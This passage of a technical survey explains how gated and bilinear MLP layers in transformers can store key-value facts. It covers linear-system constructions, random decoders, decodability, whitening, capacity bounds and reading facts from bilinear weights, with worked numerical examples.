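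The saving also depends on depth. With about $L$ layers, the construction needs about $N/L$ weights, again up to logarithmic factors. An earlier theorem that Vardi and colleagues cite shows that a ReLU network with $P$ weights and $L$ layers can produce every yes/no labeling of at most order $PL\log P$ keys, however precise its weights are. For the MLP in a transformer, which has one hidden layer, the limit is order $P\log P$, so unlimited precision could increase its capacity for yes/no facts by at most a logarithmic factor over the slab construction.

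Vardi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can find networks that memorize $N$ labels with far fewer than $N$ weights. Nichani and colleagues consider such constructions unwieldy and point out that they are not learnable if each weight has only a polylogarithmic number of bits. The deep network outputs its label as a single number, so it would need more weights to turn that number into a value vector.

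## Gated memories that solve for their weights exactly

The first matrix of a ReLU MLP sits inside the nonlinearity, so no linear equation determines it, and the ReLU constructions above had to set it with thin slabs, random directions or tiny steps. A gated MLP has two input matrices, $A$ and $G$, and once $G$ is fixed its output is linear in $A$. Dugan and colleagues use this to store facts by solving a system of linear equations. Their MLP has the form

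$$F(k) = D\,E\,(Ak \odot \sigma(Gk)).$$

The part to the right of $D$ is an encoder, which maps each key exactly to a short code for its value. The decoder $D$, a single matrix, expands the code into an output that scores the right value highest. $DE$ takes the place of $B$, so this is an ordinary gated MLP.

### Twelve answers in one matrix

The simplest encoder outputs a single number. In an example with $d = 4$, the keys are the twelve vectors $e_i - e_j$ with $i \neq j$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Dugan and colleagues call these keys two-hot because each has two nonzero entries. We can think of $e_i - e_j$ as a trip from city $i$ to city $j$, and the stored number as its fare.

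A linear map gives the trip the fare $w \cdot (e_i - e_j) = w_i - w_j$. Adding a constant to all four entries of $w$ changes no fare, so the map has only three free numbers for twelve fares. The map also makes every return fare the negative of the outward one.

The gated encoder uses the identity matrix for $G$ and a ReLU gate, and adds up its four hidden units:

$$\mathrm{enc}(k) = \sum_{p=1}^{4} \max(0, k_p)\,(Ak)_p, \qquad A = -\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 5 & 2 & 7\\ 1 & 0 & 8 & 3\\ 6 & 4 & 0 & 9\\ 2 & 5 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

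The entry of $A$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is, up to sign, the fare from city $i$ to city $j$. The key for the trip from city 2 to city 4 is $k = (0, 1, 0, -1)$, so $Ak$ is the second column of $A$ minus the fourth.

| Hidden unit | Gate | Linear term | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

The sum is 3, the correct fare. For the return trip, the key and the linear terms change sign and the gate opens unit 4 instead, so the output is 5.

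Each hidden unit is a linear memory that handles only the trips from one city. The three keys for those trips are linearly independent, so a linear function can fit their answers exactly. The encoder has 36 weights for 12 answers. At $d = 100$ it has 20,100 weights for 9,900 answers, about two per answer, while a linear map has 99 free numbers.

### A linear system for general keys

With random keys, the gate can't sort the keys so neatly, but it doesn't have to. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, describe the general method in two steps. First choose a gate that makes different hidden units respond to different parts of the input, and then find the $A$ that fits the data. A random Gaussian $G$ is good enough for the first step. If the encoder has $h$ hidden units and $t_i$ is the number it should output for key $k_i$, the second step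 is to solve

$$\sum_{r=1}^{h} \sigma(g_r \cdot k_i)\,(a_r \cdot k_i) = t_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \ldots, N.$$

Here $g_r$ and $a_r$ are the rows of $G$ and $A$. The gate values $\sigma(g_r \cdot k_i)$ are known, so each key gives one linear equation in the $hd$ entries of $A$. These equations can have a solution for every choice of targets only if $hd \geq N$. For example, with 10,000 keys and $d = 100$, 100 hidden units give as many unknowns as equations.

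The equations must also be independent. Collect the gate values in a matrix $\Sigma$ with one column per key, and let $\Sigma_S$ be the columns for a subset $S$ of the keys. Dugan and colleagues prove that for a fixed $\Sigma$ and generic keys, the system has a solution for all targets exactly when

$$d \cdot \mathrm{rank}(\Sigma_S) \geq |S| \qquad \text{for every subset } S.$$

Each independent pattern of gate values contributes $d$ unknowns, so keys whose patterns span only $r$ dimensions can have at most $rd$ independent answers. If the gate is constant, every key has the same pattern and the limit is $d$, as for a linear map. The two-hot encoder has four patterns, each shared by three keys, which is within the limit of four keys per pattern.

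For almost every choice of $G$ and the keys, the equations are independent when $hd \geq N$, provided the gate is analytic (it has a convergent Taylor series around every point) and is not a polynomial. Swish (the gate in SwiGLU) and GELU both meet these conditions. Independence fails only if certain determinants are all zero. Each determinant is an analytic function of $G$ and the keys, so it is either zero everywhere or nonzero almost everywhere. Finding one choice of $G$ and keys that makes the equations independent therefore proves the result for almost every choice.

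For that one choice, Dugan and colleagues give each key a single nonzero coordinate. The system then splits into $d$ separate systems, each with $h$ unknowns and at most $h$ keys. Each system's coefficients come from functions $\sigma(\lambda t)$ with different values of $\lambda$. If $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, these functions are linearly independent, so some choice of keys makes the equations independent too.

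A polynomial gate is subject to the feature limits described earlier. With a linear gate, the coefficients are combinations of products of two coordinates, so at $d = 100$ at most 5,050 equations can be independent, however many hidden units there are. This theorem doesn't cover ReLU, because ReLU is not analytic, but the two-hot example uses a ReLU gate successfully.

The theorem holds for "almost every" set of keys, so it does not guarantee a solution for some important sets that have measure zero, such as keys that are sums of a subject and a relation. The two-hot keys also have measure zero, but their system still has a solution. For a particular set of keys, one can check whether the system has a solution by computing its rank.

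### Codes of length log M

To output a vector, the encoder uses a separate block of hidden units for each coordinate, and $E$ adds up the units in each block. A code of $\ell$ numbers therefore takes $m \approx \ell N/d$ hidden units. $A$ stores all the facts, using $\ell$ numbers per fact, and the random matrix $G$ contains no information about them.

Setting $\ell = d$ would let the encoder output the value vectors themselves, but that takes order $dN$ weights. The decoder avoids this cost by using argmax decoding. Draw a random Gaussian $d \times \ell$ matrix $D$ and give value $j$ the code $c_j = D^\top v_j$. When the encoder produces $c_j$, the layer outputs $Dc_j$, and the score of value $i$ is

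$$v_i^\top D c_j = c_i \cdot c_j.$$

The right value therefore wins if $c_j$ has a larger inner product with itself than with any other code.

The required length is easiest to see when the values are perpendicular unit vectors, because their codes are then independent Gaussian vectors. With $D$ scaled so that its entries have variance 1, the wrong score $c_i \cdot c_j$ for a given $c_j$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\|c_j\|$. It therefore exceeds the right score $\|c_j\|^2$ with probability at most $\frac12 e^{-\|c_j\|^2/2}$. Averaged over $c_j$, this bound is $\frac12 \cdot 2^{-\ell/2}$.

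Two more numbers in the code therefore halve the chance that a given wrong value scores higher than the correct one. There are fewer than $M^2$ pairs of values, so a code slightly longer than $4\log_2 M$ is enough for all of them. With 10,000 values, 65 numbers bring the total chance of failure below 1%. Random value vectors at $d = 1{,}000$ overlap slightly, so the code needs one or two more numbers. If a particular $D$ fails, we can draw another.

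Since $\ell$ is of order $\log M$, the layer needs order $N\log M$ weights, the same order as the counting bound. At fixed precision, no code can have a length $\ell$ that grows more slowly than $\log M$, because the $\ell N$ numbers in the codes have to hold all $N\log_2 M$ bits of the fact set.

For 10,000 one-to-one facts at $d = 1{,}000$, a code of 65 numbers gives 650 hidden units and about 2 million weights, counting $B = DE$ as a full matrix. Outputting the value vectors exactly would take 30 million weights. But a Hebbian matrix stores the same facts in 1 million weights, so the gated MLP has no advantage here. It becomes useful when the fact set is too large for a matrix. For example, a million one-to-one facts at the same $d$ far exceed the capacity of any linear memory, but the gated MLP can store them with fewer than 300 weights per fact. Trained MLPs need many times fewer weights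 than this construction, as a later section describes.

### Decodability

A random unit-length value vector can serve as its own target, but some value vectors cannot. Dugan and colleagues give the example of $v_1 = e_1$ and $v_2 = 2e_1$. An output equal to $v_1$ scores 1 for $v_1$ and 2 for $v_2$, so it decodes to $v_2$ instead of $v_1$. The output $-e_1$ scores $-1$ and $-2$, so it decodes correctly to $v_1$. The full construction therefore chooses a target direction $u_j$ for each value and uses the code $D^\top u_j$.

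The decodability of a set of values is the worst normalized margin under the best choice of targets:

$$\rho(V) = \max_{u_1, \ldots, u_M}\; \min_{i \neq j}\; \frac{(v_i - v_j)\cdot u_i}{\|v_i - v_j\|\,\|u_i\|}.$$

Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between a target and the direction from a wrong value to the right one. In two dimensions, if the values are the corners of a convex polygon, the best target for each corner lies along the line that bisects its interior angle. $\rho$ is then the cosine of half the largest interior angle. The vectors for Paris, Tokyo and Nairobi in the first section form an equilateral triangle, so their decodability is $\cos 30° \approx 0.87$.

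If we add a fourth value at the center of the triangle, the zero vector, its score is always 0. The scores of the three capitals always add up to 0, so at least one of them is 0 or higher, and the fourth value can never score higher than all three. The decodability is now $-0.5$, and no layer can store a fact with the fourth value as its answer. In general, $\rho$ is positive exactly when every value is a corner of the convex hull of the set.

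When $\rho$ is positive, Dugan and colleagues prove that the random decoder works with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$\ell \geq \frac{32}{\rho^2}\,\log\frac{4M(M-1)}{\delta}.$$

The proof uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which bounds how much a random projection distorts inner products. Projecting to $\ell$ numbers typically changes each cosine by about $1/\sqrt\ell$. These changes must be smaller than $\rho$ to keep the margins positive, which gives the factor $1/\rho^2$.

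For unit-length values whose largest inner product is $\mu$, choosing $u_i = v_i$ shows that $\rho$ is at least $\sqrt{(1-\mu)/2}$. This bound is about 0.64 for 10,000 random values at $d = 1{,}000$ and tends to 0.71 as $d$ grows, so for random values $\rho$ affects only the constant. The theorem's constant is loose, however. With $\delta = 1\%$, the theorem requires a code of about 1,900 numbers in this example, while the direct calculation gave fewer than 70.

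The table shows how the proven costs grow. The last column leaves out constant factors, so it indicates only rough proportions.

| Memory | Order of weights | $N = M = 10{,}000$, $d = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Counting bound | $N\log M$ | 92,000 |
| Encoder and random decoder | $\rho^{-2}N\log M$ | 220,000 |
| Exact output of a vector | $dN$ | 10 million |
| NTK construction, as Dugan and colleagues state it | $N\log^{12} M$ | $4 \times 10^{15}$ |

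The last row is a proven guarantee for the linearized network of Nichani and colleagues, though their theorem gives an exponent higher than 12. In experiments by Dugan and colleagues, the NTK construction needed only 5 to 150 times as many weights as the encoder and decoder.

When $\rho$ is small, the random decoder can be worse than outputting the targets exactly. For 100 values spaced evenly around a circle, $\rho$ is about 0.03 and $\rho^{-2}$ is about 1,000, so the theorem requires codes of many thousands of numbers. The encoder could instead output the two-dimensional targets directly. More generally, a code never needs more than $d$ numbers, which limits the parameter count to order $dN$ for any positive $\rho$.

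### Whitening the values

Decodability changes when the values are stretched or squeezed. If we shrink the horizontal coordinates of the triangle of capitals by a factor of ten, Paris moves to $(0.1, 0)$ and the interior angle there grows to about 160°. As a result, $\rho$ falls from 0.87 to 0.17 and $\rho^{-2}$ rises 26-fold.

Stretching the triangle back restores the original $\rho$, and an MLP can include this step without adding weights. Suppose an MLP with output matrix $B$ stores a fact set for the transformed values $Tv_j$. Because $(Tv_j)\cdot o = v_j \cdot (T^\top o)$ for any output $o$, replacing $B$ with $T^\top B$ makes the MLP store the fact set for the original values $v_j$.

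The ideal $T$ would maximize $\rho$. Dugan and colleagues instead use whitening, a standard transformation that makes the values vary equally in all directions. Whitening often improves $\rho$ but does not always maximize it. For the squeezed triangle, it recovers the equilateral triangle up to scale.

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested how $\rho$ affects MLP size. They drew random unit vectors, stretched them unevenly and searched for the smallest MLP that stored a random one-to-one fact set without error. Across different amounts of stretching, $\rho$ predicted the size of both constructed and trained MLPs with an $R^2$ above 0.97. Whitening shrank the constructed MLPs by a factor of up to 32, but they report that it also makes an MLP harder for a transformer to use. A later section covers this trade-off.

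The largest inner product between two values was a much poorer predictor, with an $R^2$ of 0.44 for constructed MLPs and 0.10 for trained ones. One weakness of this measure is that adding the same long vector to every value makes them all nearly parallel but leaves their differences, and therefore $\rho$, unchanged.

The trained MLPs probably had to be larger because stretched embeddings make gradient descent less effective. Dugan and colleagues instead interpret the result as evidence that $\rho$ is a property of near-optimal fact-storing MLPs in general. But by their own invariance argument, the smallest MLP that can store a fact set has the same size for the values $v_j$ and $Tv_j$, at least with unlimited precision. The input matrices can absorb a stretching of the keys in the same way. The experiment varied $\rho$ by this kind of stretching, so it can't have changed how many facts the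 best MLP could store.

### Precision

The theorem gives the number of weights, but the counting bound is in bits, so the precision of each weight also matters. In the two-hot encoder, the entries of $A$ are the code numbers, and the decoder tolerates errors in them. If the entries of $D$ are random signs, Dugan and colleagues prove that a relative error of up to $\varepsilon$ in every code number lowers the guaranteed margin from $\rho/2$ to $\rho/2 - 4\varepsilon$. With $\rho = 0.7$, the margin stays positive even with errors of 8%, so a fixed number of bits per weight is enough.

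For general keys, Dugan and colleagues state that order $\log N$ bits per weight suffice, but their theorem's assumptions don't fit the construction. The theorem requires $N$ to be much larger than $hd$, which means many more equations than unknowns, but the encoder needs $hd \geq N$ to solve its equations for every fact set. The theorem also assumes that the gate's average over random rows is zero, which is false for ReLU, Swish and GELU.

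The missing proof matters because a system with exactly as many unknowns as equations can have very large solutions, which would need high precision. Adding hidden units would probably solve the problem, because with twice as many unknowns as equations there are many solutions, and we can pick the one with the smallest weights.

### What the gate contributes

In an ungated MLP with a fixed first matrix, only the output weights enter the equations linearly, so each hidden unit supplies one unknown per output coordinate. Solving $N$ equations per coordinate therefore takes $N$ hidden units. A gated unit supplies $d$ unknowns per output coordinate, so $N/d$ units are enough.

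An ungated MLP can imitate the gated solution. As in the linearized network described earlier, two hidden units with slightly different rows and opposite output weights act like one gated unit whose gate is the derivative of $\sigma$. We can solve the linear system for that gate, then replace each gated unit with a pair of ungated ones. The pair has $4d$ weights, counting its columns of $B$, while the gated unit has $3d$. Gating therefore improves the constant, but the order remains $N\log M$.

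For ReLU, Dugan and colleagues report that these pairs need up to four times fewer weights than the slab construction of Bubeck and colleagues. Dugan and colleagues also prove the $N\log M$ result for ReLU directly, using the slab construction to produce each number of the code. This takes $4\ell\lceil N/d\rceil$ hidden units.

In the two-hot example, a plain ReLU layer is even smaller than the gated one. Scale the fares to lie between 0 and 1, put ones on the diagonal of $A$, and use

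$$\mathrm{enc}(k) = \sum_{p=1}^{4}\max(0, (Ak)_p - 1).$$

For a trip from city $i$ to city $j$, unit $i$ outputs the fare, and the other three units receive an input of zero or less. Counting biases and output weights, this encoder has 24 weights and the gated one has 36.

For general keys, gating is more precise in practice. The ungated pair subtracts two nearly equal activations and divides by a small step, while a gated unit multiplies its two terms directly. Dugan and colleagues tested the NTK construction in its gated form because the ungated form was too sensitive to small changes in the key for a transformer to use. In their 2026 follow-up, Garcia and colleagues keep the gate but make it linear, and replace the linear system with a Hebbian sum whose weight count is of the same order.

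## Bilinear memories as Hebbian storage of products

Dugan and colleagues fill one input matrix of a gated MLP with random numbers and solve for the other. Garcia and colleagues leave both input matrices random and store the facts in the output matrix, using the Hebbian rule. Their bilinear MLP is almost as easy to analyze as a Hebbian matrix.

### The construction

Take a one-to-one fact set in which key $k_i$ belongs with value $v_i$.

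1. Fill the $m \times d$ matrices $A$ and $G$ with independent standard Gaussian numbers.
2. For each stored key, compute the $m$ products $\phi(k_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}(Ak_i \odot Gk_i)$.
3. Set $B = \sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top$.

For any query $k$, the layer then outputs

$$F(k) = B\,\phi(k) = \sum_i v_i\,K(k_i, k), \qquad K(x, y) = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(y).$$

This is a Hebbian memory that measures similarity between keys with a kernel $K$ instead of the inner product. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues) describes it as a soft lookup, in which a stored key is very similar to itself and only slightly similar to the others, so its own value dominates the sum.

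On average, $K(x, y)$ equals $(x \cdot y)^2$. A hidden unit with rows $a$ and $g$ contributes $(a \cdot x)(a \cdot y)$ times $(g \cdot x)(g \cdot y)$. These two factors are independent and each averages $x \cdot y$, so their product averages $(x \cdot y)^2$. With $m$ hidden units, $K(x, y)$ differs from this average by a random error. For unit-length keys with inner product $\rho$, the error has variance $(1 + 4\rho^2 + 3\rho^4)/m$.

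At $d = 1{,}000$ and $m = 4{,}000$, a key's similarity to itself is therefore $1 \pm 0.045$. Two random keys have a squared inner product of about 0.001, but the random error is about 0.016, so their similarity is almost all error. Making the error as small as the squared inner product takes about $d^2$ hidden units. The memory works with far fewer, because similarities between different keys only have to be small. These similarities are about $1/\sqrt m$ in size, compared with $1/\sqrt d$ in a Hebbian matrix, so the layer behaves roughly as if its keys had $m$ dimensions.

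A bilinear MLP without biases gives the same output for $k$ and $-k$, because changing the sign of the key changes the sign of both factors in every product. It therefore can't store different answers for a key and its negative. In the fare example of the previous section, it would have to give every return trip the same fare as the outward one. Random keys are almost never close to opposite, so this limitation doesn't affect the theory for isotropic embeddings.

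### Signal and cross-talk

The margin of fact $i$ over a wrong value $v_j$ is

$$\underbrace{K(k_i, k_i)\,(v_i - v_j)\cdot v_i}_{\text{signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{t \neq i} K(k_t, k_i)\,(v_i - v_j)\cdot v_t}_{\text{cross-talk}}.$$

For isotropic embeddings the signal is close to 1. The cross-talk has about $N$ terms of random sign, each a similarity of size $1/\sqrt m$ times an inner product of order $1/\sqrt d$, so its typical size is of order $\sqrt{N/(md)}$. Every margin has to be positive at once, which adds a factor of $\sqrt{\log N}$. Garcia and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the smallest margin is at least

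$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{N\log N}{md}}$$

for some constant $C$. This is positive when $md > C^2 N\log N$. Since the layer has $3md$ weights, it stores $N$ facts in order $N\log N$ weights.

The proof doesn't give a useful value for $C$, but we can estimate one with the argument that gave the Hebbian matrix its constant of 8. Wrong scores have a variance of about $N/(md)$, plus $3N/d^3$ from the squared inner products themselves. Treating the scores as Gaussian and leaving out smaller corrections, the memory stores every fact as long as

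$$8N\log N < \frac{md}{1 + 3m/d^2}.$$

| Hidden width $m$ at $d = 1{,}000$ | Weights | Estimated facts | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 million | 13,000 | 0.060 |
| 4,000 | 12 million | 46,000 | 0.059 |
| 50,000 | 150 million | 420,000 | 0.052 |
| 500,000 | 1.5 billion | 1.7 million | 0.024 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.8 million | 0 |

At the common width $m = 4d$, this memory stores about as many facts as the best single matrix, which has one twelfth of the weights. Even a Hebbian matrix holds three times as many bits per weight as this memory. But the products let the layer keep growing after a matrix has reached its limit. For 10,000 facts, the estimate gives about 740 hidden units, close to the 650 in the encoder and decoder of Dugan and colleagues.

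### The widths that the theorem covers

The last rows of the table level off because squared features run out at a width of about $d^2/2$, the feature count of a bilinear layer. The full theorem shows this limit too. With $L = \log(C_0N^2/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $C_0$ is a large constant, the smallest margin is at least

$$1 - C_1\sqrt{\frac{L}{m}} - C_2\sqrt{\frac{L}{d-1}} - C_3\sqrt{\frac{LN}{d^3}} - C_4\sqrt{\frac{LN}{md}}.$$

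The first two corrections come mainly from random variation in a key's similarity to itself and from overlap between values. The $d^3$ term comes from the average similarity between different keys, which is $1/d$. Adding hidden units doesn't reduce this term. However, the theorem assumes that $m$ is at most $d^2/L$, and up to that width the last term is larger than the $d^3$ term, apart from constants.

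The theorem also requires $m \geq L^3$, so it applies to some widths only if $d \geq L^2$. Even with $C_0 = 1$ and $\delta = 1\%$, $L$ is about 23 for 10,000 facts. When $d = 1{,}000$, the theorem then applies to widths from about 12,000 to 43,000, well above the usual 4,000. For a million facts, $L$ is about 32, and the theorem applies to no width when $d = 1{,}000$.

These restrictions seem to come from the proof. In tests with isotropic embeddings, including some at $d = 64$, Garcia and colleagues found that the smallest margin closely followed the predicted formula, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.97.

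The theorem covers only one-to-one fact sets, and this restriction matters more. As in the simplest Hermite memory, all the keys stored with a wrong value add to that value's score at full strength, so with yes/no answers the variance of the cross-talk is about $N(1/m + 3/d^2)$. At $d = 100$ with 10,000 facts, this variance is at least 3, so the memory gets many answers wrong at any width. These errors come from using the Hebbian rule with random products, since a bilinear MLP with 100 well-chosen hidden units can store 10,100 such facts, as shown earlier using Cover's theorem.

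### In what sense the rate is optimal

Garcia and colleagues call their rate information-theoretically optimal because the counting bound also grows as $N\log N$ when there are as many values as facts. But the counting bound assumes a fixed number of bits per weight, while their theorem allows weights of unlimited precision. When they limit the precision, their proof needs order $\log d$ bits per weight, or order $N\log N\log d$ bits in total, which is a factor of $\log d$ more than the counting bound.

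The proof uses the same idea as the rounding argument for the Hebbian matrix of Nichani and colleagues. It assumes that every margin is at least a constant and that $N$ is at most a fixed power of $d$. If no matrix in the layer stretches a vector by more than a factor $S$, moving the weights by a total distance $\Delta$ moves the output for a unit-length key by at most $3S^2\Delta$. Since $S$ is at most a power of $d$, order $\log d$ bits are enough to keep every margin positive.

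The extra logarithm may come only from this worst-case argument. We can round $A$ and $G$ before computing $B$, so their errors need not affect the stored facts. If the rounding errors in $B$ behaved like independent noise, a relative error of 10% in each entry would add noise a tenth as large as the existing cross-talk. A fixed number of bits might therefore be enough, but this argument does not prove it.

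Garcia and colleagues also show that no better choice of hidden units could improve the margin by much, as long as the units don't depend on the values. Arrange the similarities of all $N$ stored keys in an $N \times N$ matrix. With $m$ hidden units this matrix has at most $m$ nonzero eigenvalues, none of them negative. If each key has similarity 1 to itself, the eigenvalues add up to $N$, so their squares add up to at least $N^2/m$. That is also the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries. The diagonal accounts for only $N$ of it, so for at least one key, the squared similarities to the other keys must add up to

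$$\frac{N}{m} - 1 \quad \text{or more}.$$

Random products give about $N/m$. For 46,000 facts at $m = 4{,}000$ and $d = 1{,}000$, the best possible hidden units would therefore reduce typical cross-talk by only about 5% compared with random products.

This bound assumes that the hidden units are chosen without knowledge of the values, unlike in a trained MLP, and that the output matrix follows the Hebbian rule. It becomes vacuous once $m$ reaches $N$, where exact recall is possible.

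### Embeddings with preferred directions

Garcia and colleagues describe the geometry of non-isotropic embeddings with four numbers, each about 1 for random embeddings. Let $K_{ti}$ be the similarity of keys $t$ and $i$. For a fact $i$ and a wrong value $j$, let $\theta_{ij}$ be the angle between the vector of similarities $K_{ti}$ and the vector of inner products $(v_i - v_j)\cdot v_t$, where $t$ runs over the other facts.

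| Statistic | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Key crowding, $P_\text{key}$ | $\max_i\sqrt{\sum_{t\neq i}K_{ti}^2}\;\big/\sqrt{N/m}$ | How strongly a query activates other facts |
| Value crowding, $P_\text{val}$ | $\max_{i\neq j}\sqrt{\sum_{t\neq i}((v_i-v_j)\cdot v_t)^2}\;\big/\sqrt{N/d}$ | How much other values interfere with telling two values apart |
| Key-value alignment, $P_\text{align}$ | $\max_{i\neq j}\lvert\cos\theta_{ij}\rvert\;\big/\sqrt{\log N/N}$ | Whether the facts that a query activates are also the ones whose values interfere |
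| Signal strength, $S_\text{sig}$ | $\min_i K_{ii}\cdot\min_{i\neq j}(v_i-v_j)\cdot v_i\;\big/\bigl(1-\sqrt{\log N/d}\bigr)$ | How strongly a key retrieves its own value |

The cross-talk is the inner product of the two lists, which equals the product of their lengths and $\cos\theta_{ij}$. Replacing each factor by its worst case gives, for $d \geq 4\log N$,

$$\text{smallest margin} \;\geq\; \tfrac12 S_\text{sig} - P_\text{key}P_\text{val}P_\text{align}\sqrt{\frac{N\log N}{md}}.$$

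The number of weights needed is then of order

$$\frac{N\log N}{S_\text{sig}^2}\;P_\text{align}^2\,P_\text{val}^2\,P_\text{key}^2.$$

Doubling any of the three penalties, or halving the signal, quadruples the guaranteed cost.

As an example of alignment, suppose the keys for Norway and Sweden are similar, and so are the vectors for Oslo and Stockholm. A query about Norway then also activates the fact about Sweden, which raises the score of Stockholm, the wrong answer whose score was already closest to Oslo's. Because the formula takes the absolute value of the cosine, it counts cross-talk as harmful even when the cross-talk helps the right answer.

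Signal strength can be negative. In the earlier example with $v_1 = e_1$ and $v_2 = 2e_1$, the product $(v_1 - v_2)\cdot v_1$ is $-1$, so the memory tends to return $v_2$ even without cross-talk. The bound excludes such values. Using target directions other than the value vectors can help, and the algorithm of Garcia and colleagues allows this, although their theorems use the value vectors.

The cost formula implies growth as $N\log N$ only if the four statistics stay roughly constant as the memory grows. This is because each penalty includes a division by its own isotropic baseline, and the product of these baselines is exactly the factor $\sqrt{N\log N/(md)}$.

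Correlated keys can greatly increase the number of parameters the guarantee requires. If every two keys have an inner product of 0.3, their similarity is about 0.09 at any width, and $P_\text{key}^2$ is about $0.0081m + 1.4$. At $m = 4{,}000$, this multiplies the required number of parameters by 34. Because $P_\text{key}^2$ grows nearly in proportion to the width $m$, the width cancels out of the condition, and adding hidden units hardly helps.

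Garcia and colleagues tested the bound by stretching random embeddings along one direction and rescaling them to unit length. With 128 facts, $d = 64$ and $m = 512$, the bound tracked the smallest margin with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95, whether they stretched the keys, the values or both.

They got a similar fit with vectors from a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. As keys and values, they used the inputs and outputs of the MLP in its middle layer, recorded while the model read Wikipedia text. This test had at most 128 facts in 1,024 dimensions, few enough for a single matrix to recall exactly if the keys are linearly independent. A separate capacity test used a modified version of the memory with up to 16,384 facts and required 98% of them to be correct. In that test, the number of weights grew roughly as $N\log N$.

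### Whitening the hidden units

The modification reduces key crowding by replacing $B$ with $B\hat\Sigma^{-1}$, where $\hat\Sigma = \frac1N\sum_i \phi(k_i)\phi(k_i)^\top$ measures how the hidden units vary together over the stored keys. This has the same effect as whitening the hidden units and, like whitening the values, adds no weights. Garcia and colleagues add a tiny multiple of the identity matrix to $\hat\Sigma$ before inverting it.

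They prove that whitening minimizes the sum of all squared similarities for a fixed average similarity of a key to itself. That sum is only a loose upper bound on the crowding around the worst key. But the whitened matrix is also, up to a constant factor, the least-squares fit of the value vectors to the hidden units, so no choice of $B$ gives a smaller total squared error in the output.

Whitening helps isotropic keys more when $m$ is closer to $N$. By the earlier estimate, storing 2,048 facts at $d = 128$ takes about 1,000 hidden units. The squared similarities for each key then total at least $N/m - 1 \approx 1$, compared with about 2 for random products. Whitening should help much less at $d = 1{,}000$ and $m = 4d$, where it could reduce cross-talk by only 5%.

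Whitening helps more when keys are crowded, because it shrinks the directions that many keys share. When Garcia and colleagues stretched keys and values 2.5-fold along one direction, the plain construction no longer followed $N\log N$ growth, and whitening improved capacity much more than it had for isotropic embeddings.

A further version also adapts the input matrices to the facts. It starts from the random $A$ and $G$ and the Hebbian $B$, then:

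1. holds $A$ and $B$ fixed and finds the $G$ that brings the outputs closest to the value vectors;
2. holds the new $G$ and the old $B$ fixed and does the same for $A$;
3. discards the old $B$ and computes a whitened one from the new hidden units.

The products are linear in $A$ when $G$ is fixed and linear in $G$ when $A$ is fixed, so each step is an ordinary least-squares problem. A later section compares the sizes of these memories and trained MLPs.

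### Is every MLP a Hebbian memory?

Whitening also leads to the claim in the paper's title. Take any layer $F(k) = B\phi(k)$, choose some inputs $k_1, \ldots, k_N$, and let $y_i = F(k_i)$ be the layer's own outputs. If $\hat\Sigma$ is invertible, then for every $k$,

$$\frac1N\sum_i y_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(k) = B\hat\Sigma\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(k) = B\phi(k) = F(k).$$

The left side is a Hebbian memory that stores the outputs $y_i$, with $\phi(k_i)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(k)$ as its similarity measure. Garcia and colleagues conclude that every such MLP is a Hebbian memory after whitening.

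The identity is correct, but it holds for any function $\phi$ whenever $\hat\Sigma$ is invertible, because a least-squares fit to data from a linear map recovers the map. Invertibility requires at least as many inputs as hidden units, and no hidden unit that is a weighted sum of the others. The identity therefore also holds for an untrained MLP with random weights, and for inputs unrelated to the stored facts.

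The identity therefore can't show how a trained layer stores facts. With $\phi(k) = k$, it applies to both the plain Hebbian matrix and the best matrix, although the Hebbian matrix needs four times as many weights to store the same facts. The two matrices differ in their outputs $y_i$, which the identity doesn't determine. In a memory near its limit, these outputs consist mostly of cross-talk and may look nothing like the value vectors.

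The identity is more useful for design, because it turns the search for a good MLP into a search for a good similarity measure. To make a claim about trained MLPs, one would have to specify which similarity measure training produces and how far the outputs are from the values. Garcia and colleagues include how pretrained language models store facts among their open questions.

### Reading facts from bilinear weights

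Bilinear layers also interest researchers who want to understand networks from their weights alone. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, point out that a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers, fully describes such a layer. For any fixed output direction, the tensor reduces to a symmetric matrix. Its eigenvectors are the input directions that affect the output independently of one another, and its eigenvalues are how strong each effect is. They report interpretable low-rank structure, with a few eigenvectors mattering most, in toy tasks, image classification and language modeling. The earlier *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) found that weight decay and noise during training make the features easier to interpret.

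Applied to a fact memory, this method gives one matrix per value. The score of value $j$ is $v_j \cdot F(k) = k^\top Q_j k$, and with very many hidden units the memory of Garcia and colleagues has

$$Q_j \approx k_jk_j^\top + \sum_{t\neq j}(v_j\cdot v_t)\,k_tk_t^\top.$$

If the first term dominates, the leading eigenvector of $Q_j$ is, up to sign, the key paired with value $j$. Anyone could then read the fact from the weights without running the layer on candidate keys.

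A rough calculation suggests that searching for a key among the eigenvectors of $Q_j$ fails at a much smaller $N$ than recall does. Recall is affected by the noise in $Q_j$ only along the stored keys, where its size is about $\sqrt{N/(md)}$. An eigenvector search is affected by noise in every direction, and the largest eigenvalue of the noise is about $\sqrt{2N/m}$. The correct key contributes an eigenvalue of 1, so it stands out clearly only when $N$ is below about $m/2$.

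At $d = 1{,}000$ and $m = 4{,}000$, keys can be read from the eigenvectors for about 2,000 facts, while the layer can recall about 46,000. With 46,000 facts stored, noise eigenvalues reach almost 5 and hide the key. Reading keys this way takes at least two hidden units, or 6,000 weights, per fact, compared with about 260 weights per fact for a memory filled to its recall limit. Structure that stands out in the eigenvectors of a trained layer is therefore more likely to come from patterns that many inputs share than from densely packed individual facts.

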